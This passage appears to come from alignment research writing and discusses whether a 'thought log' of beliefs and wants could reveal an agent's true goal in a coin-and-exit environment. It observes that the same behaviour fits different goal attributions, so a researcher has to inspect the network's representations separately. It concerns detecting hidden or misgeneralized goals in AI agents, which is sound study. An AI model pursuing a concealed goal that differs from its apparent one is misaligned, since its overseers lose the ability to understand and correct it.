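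A thought log would be more informative than a list of features such as "coin" and "exit", because it would have to distinguish "believes that there is a coin to the left" from "wants to reach the exit". It would also have to include a constant goal in every entry, even if the state behind it never changes.

The triviality problem would apply to the log too. The agent that always runs to the exit could have a log that reads "wants the exit" or one that reads "wants the coin, believes it is at the exit", and both would fit everything the agent does. To choose between them, a researcher would have to check separately whether the network represents the coin's actual location.
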